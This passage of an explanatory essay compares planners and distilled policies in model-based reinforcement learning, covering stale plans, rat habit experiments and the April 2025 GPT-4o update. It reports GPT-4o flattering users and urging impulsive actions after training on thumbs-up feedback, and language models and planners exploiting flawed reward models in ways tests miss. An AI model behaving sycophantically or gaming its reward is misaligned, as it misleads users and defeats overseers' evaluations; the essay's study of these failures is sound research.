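4. Repeat this for tens of thousands of plans, then train a policy network to output the saved action for each saved state.

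The agent never tries the plans in the real environment during this process. On 8-by-8 grids, the planner reached the goal in 94.0% of tests and the policy in 91.4%. On 16-by-16 grids, the figures were 66.4% and 52.6%. The policy chose an action in under a thousandth of a second, while the planner took 0.03 seconds on the small grids and 0.51 on the large ones.

In the same paper, the planner's success rate fell to 25.6% on the small grids and 7.8% on the large ones when the researchers trained the model without adding random noise to the actions. Each move is one of four directions, but the planner searches over blends, such as 40% north and 60% east, and rounds the result to a single direction at the end. Without the noise, the model had been trained only on single directions, and the planner found blends for which the predicted reward was far too high.

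Henaff and colleagues didn't distill this failing planner, but a policy trained on its plans would probably have learned many of its bad moves. Imitation can filter out a planner's mistakes if they are rare among similar states, as in the toy case with 100 states, but this planner failed in most tests. Retraining the model with noise would fix the planner from its next decision but leave the policy unchanged. To fix the policy, the researchers would have to remake all the plans and retrain on them. For the large grids they used 75,000 plans, which would take more than ten hours at half a second each if the planner made them one at a time.

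Current agents plan and distill continuously, so they always have to deal with outdated plans. Boyalakuntla and colleagues store the planner's proposed actions with each recorded transition and train the policy on them later, when the model may have changed. They emphasize episodes with high real returns, which helps filter out exploits because a plan that only looked good in the model is unlikely to come from a successful episode.

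*EfficientTDMPC* (2026) notes that stored actions become stale late in training, which probably slows learning. To refresh them, BMPC plans again from the stored states with the latest model. But the new plans may contain actions that the model has never been trained on, and the policy then learns to imitate them. *EfficientTDMPC* therefore penalizes uncertainty when it replans, which favors actions whose predicted returns are reliable, even if those returns are somewhat lower.

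A learned planner that replaces search also has to be retrained when the world model is corrected, because its weights reflect the old predictions. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains networks to propose and improve plans inside a frozen world model. To correct the model, the method fine-tunes it on the planner's real failures, then retrains the planner.

### Habits in rats and people

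Psychologists have studied the same contrast in animals for decades. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes the standard experiment. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a pellet. The experimenters make the pellets unattractive, either by feeding the rat beforehand or by pairing the food with illness. They then return the rat to the lever but deliver no pellets, so the rat can't learn from the results of pressing that it is no longer worthwhile.

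After moderate training, rats press a lever for food much less once the food has lost its value. After extensive training, they press about as often as before. Daw and colleagues explain this with two systems in the brain. One searches the expected consequences of each action, as a planner does, so it reacts as soon as the food loses its value. The other stores a single number for the long-run value of each action, without recording what the reward was, so the number doesn't change when the food becomes unattractive.

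One proposal is that the brain relies on either search or stored values, whichever is more certain. Search makes better use of limited experience, so it dominates early in training. Each further step of search adds some error, so stored values eventually take over for actions far from the reward. The proposal also accounts for some exceptions. Rats that learn two actions for two different rewards remain sensitive to changes in a reward's value even after long training. There is weaker evidence that the same is true of entering the food tray, which comes right before the reward.

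Damage to different brain regions can affect the two systems separately. Rats with lesions in the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habits, keep adjusting their lever pressing to the change no matter how long they have trained. Lesions in part of the prefrontal cortex make even moderately trained rats insensitive to it.

Pressing the lever was sensible when the rat learned it, so this is evidence about stored behavior, not exploitation. The effect of long training is also hard to find in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, report that three studies failed to replicate the main human experiment. In their own version, which used 107 students and money instead of food, they found no difference between one day of training and three.

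Apparent habits were also more common in people for whom the devaluation had not fully worked. Someone who still wants the food and presses a key to get it is not acting out of habit. The same problem arises in the LoCA experiments. DreamerV2 kept heading for T1, but its model still predicted 2.5 points there, so the behavior didn't persist only in the actor's weights. Researchers who want to show that a policy has kept an exploit must first check that the model no longer predicts a reward for it.

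### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version's responses were sycophantic, meaning that they were too focused on pleasing the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), they flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

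OpenAI trains such models with reinforcement learning on a mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

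The reward signals were used only during training, so removing the new one from the training recipe would not have changed the released model's answers. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI first added instructions to the system prompt, the text supplied to the model before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm but did not change the model's weights. On Monday the company began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If ChatGPT had instead used the new reward score to pick the best of several answers from the old model, OpenAI could have stopped the behavior by changing the score.

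The case is good evidence that behavior learned from a flawed score can persist in use when nothing computes the score anymore. The evidence is limited because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. The case also shows a practical advantage of storing behavior in weights, because OpenAI could go back to a version whose behavior it already knew.

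### New exploits after a correction

Retraining on a corrected score removes an exploit only if the new score no longer overrates it, and the optimizer may find other exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a case in which it did. A language model had learned to exploit a reward model, and the researchers used its answers to retrain the reward model against the exploits they had identified. The new reward model was about as accurate on the test set as the old one. When they trained a language model against it, the reward kept rising while scores on a separate evaluation rose and then fell. Most of the exploits differed from those in the first run.

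*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected reward functions using feedback, then trained new policies on them from different random starting weights. Most performed well, even with longer training. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task, however, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than had been used during the repair. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as in the repair. Similar caution probably applies to a planner's search budget, since a correction that works under a short search may fail under a longer one.

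### What a fixed policy has in its favor

A planner responds quickly to new errors in its model as well as to corrections. When Wan and colleagues cleared the stored experience, the model became accurate about T1 but inaccurate about most other places. A planner using that model would act on the new errors at its next decision, whereas a frozen policy would be unaffected.

Engineers can also test a frozen policy before release and expect the results to remain valid in similar situations. If the policy passes 300 tests drawn at random from the situations it will face, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of those situations. The same holds for a planner with a frozen model and a fixed search budget, but only until someone changes the model or the budget.

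Suppose that one action sequence in a hundred million exploits a severe error in the model, and that the planner always chooses such a sequence if it samples one. A planner that draws 9,000 random sequences per decision will find one in about 1 decision in 11,000, so 300 test decisions would almost certainly miss the problem. If faster hardware later allows 90 million sequences per decision, the planner will find one in 59% of decisions. Faster hardware lets a frozen policy act sooner but doesn't change which actions it chooses. The policy can still behave badly in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't search for the model's errors when it acts.

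Behavior that exploits a flaw in the training score will tend to pass a test that shares the flaw. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update before releasing it, and most results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive response from a small group of users. The measures in such user trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem.

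*Back on Track* (2026) combines the two approaches in a robot. A fixed policy acts by default, and a planner takes over when a monitor detects that the policy needs help. The planner samples action sequences around the policy's choice, following patterns in the recorded actions, then executes the first few actions of the best sequence and hands control back. This lets the robot correct the policy's learned mistakes without retraining it. According to the paper, the planner can still exploit errors in the world model, although sampling near familiar actions makes this less common.
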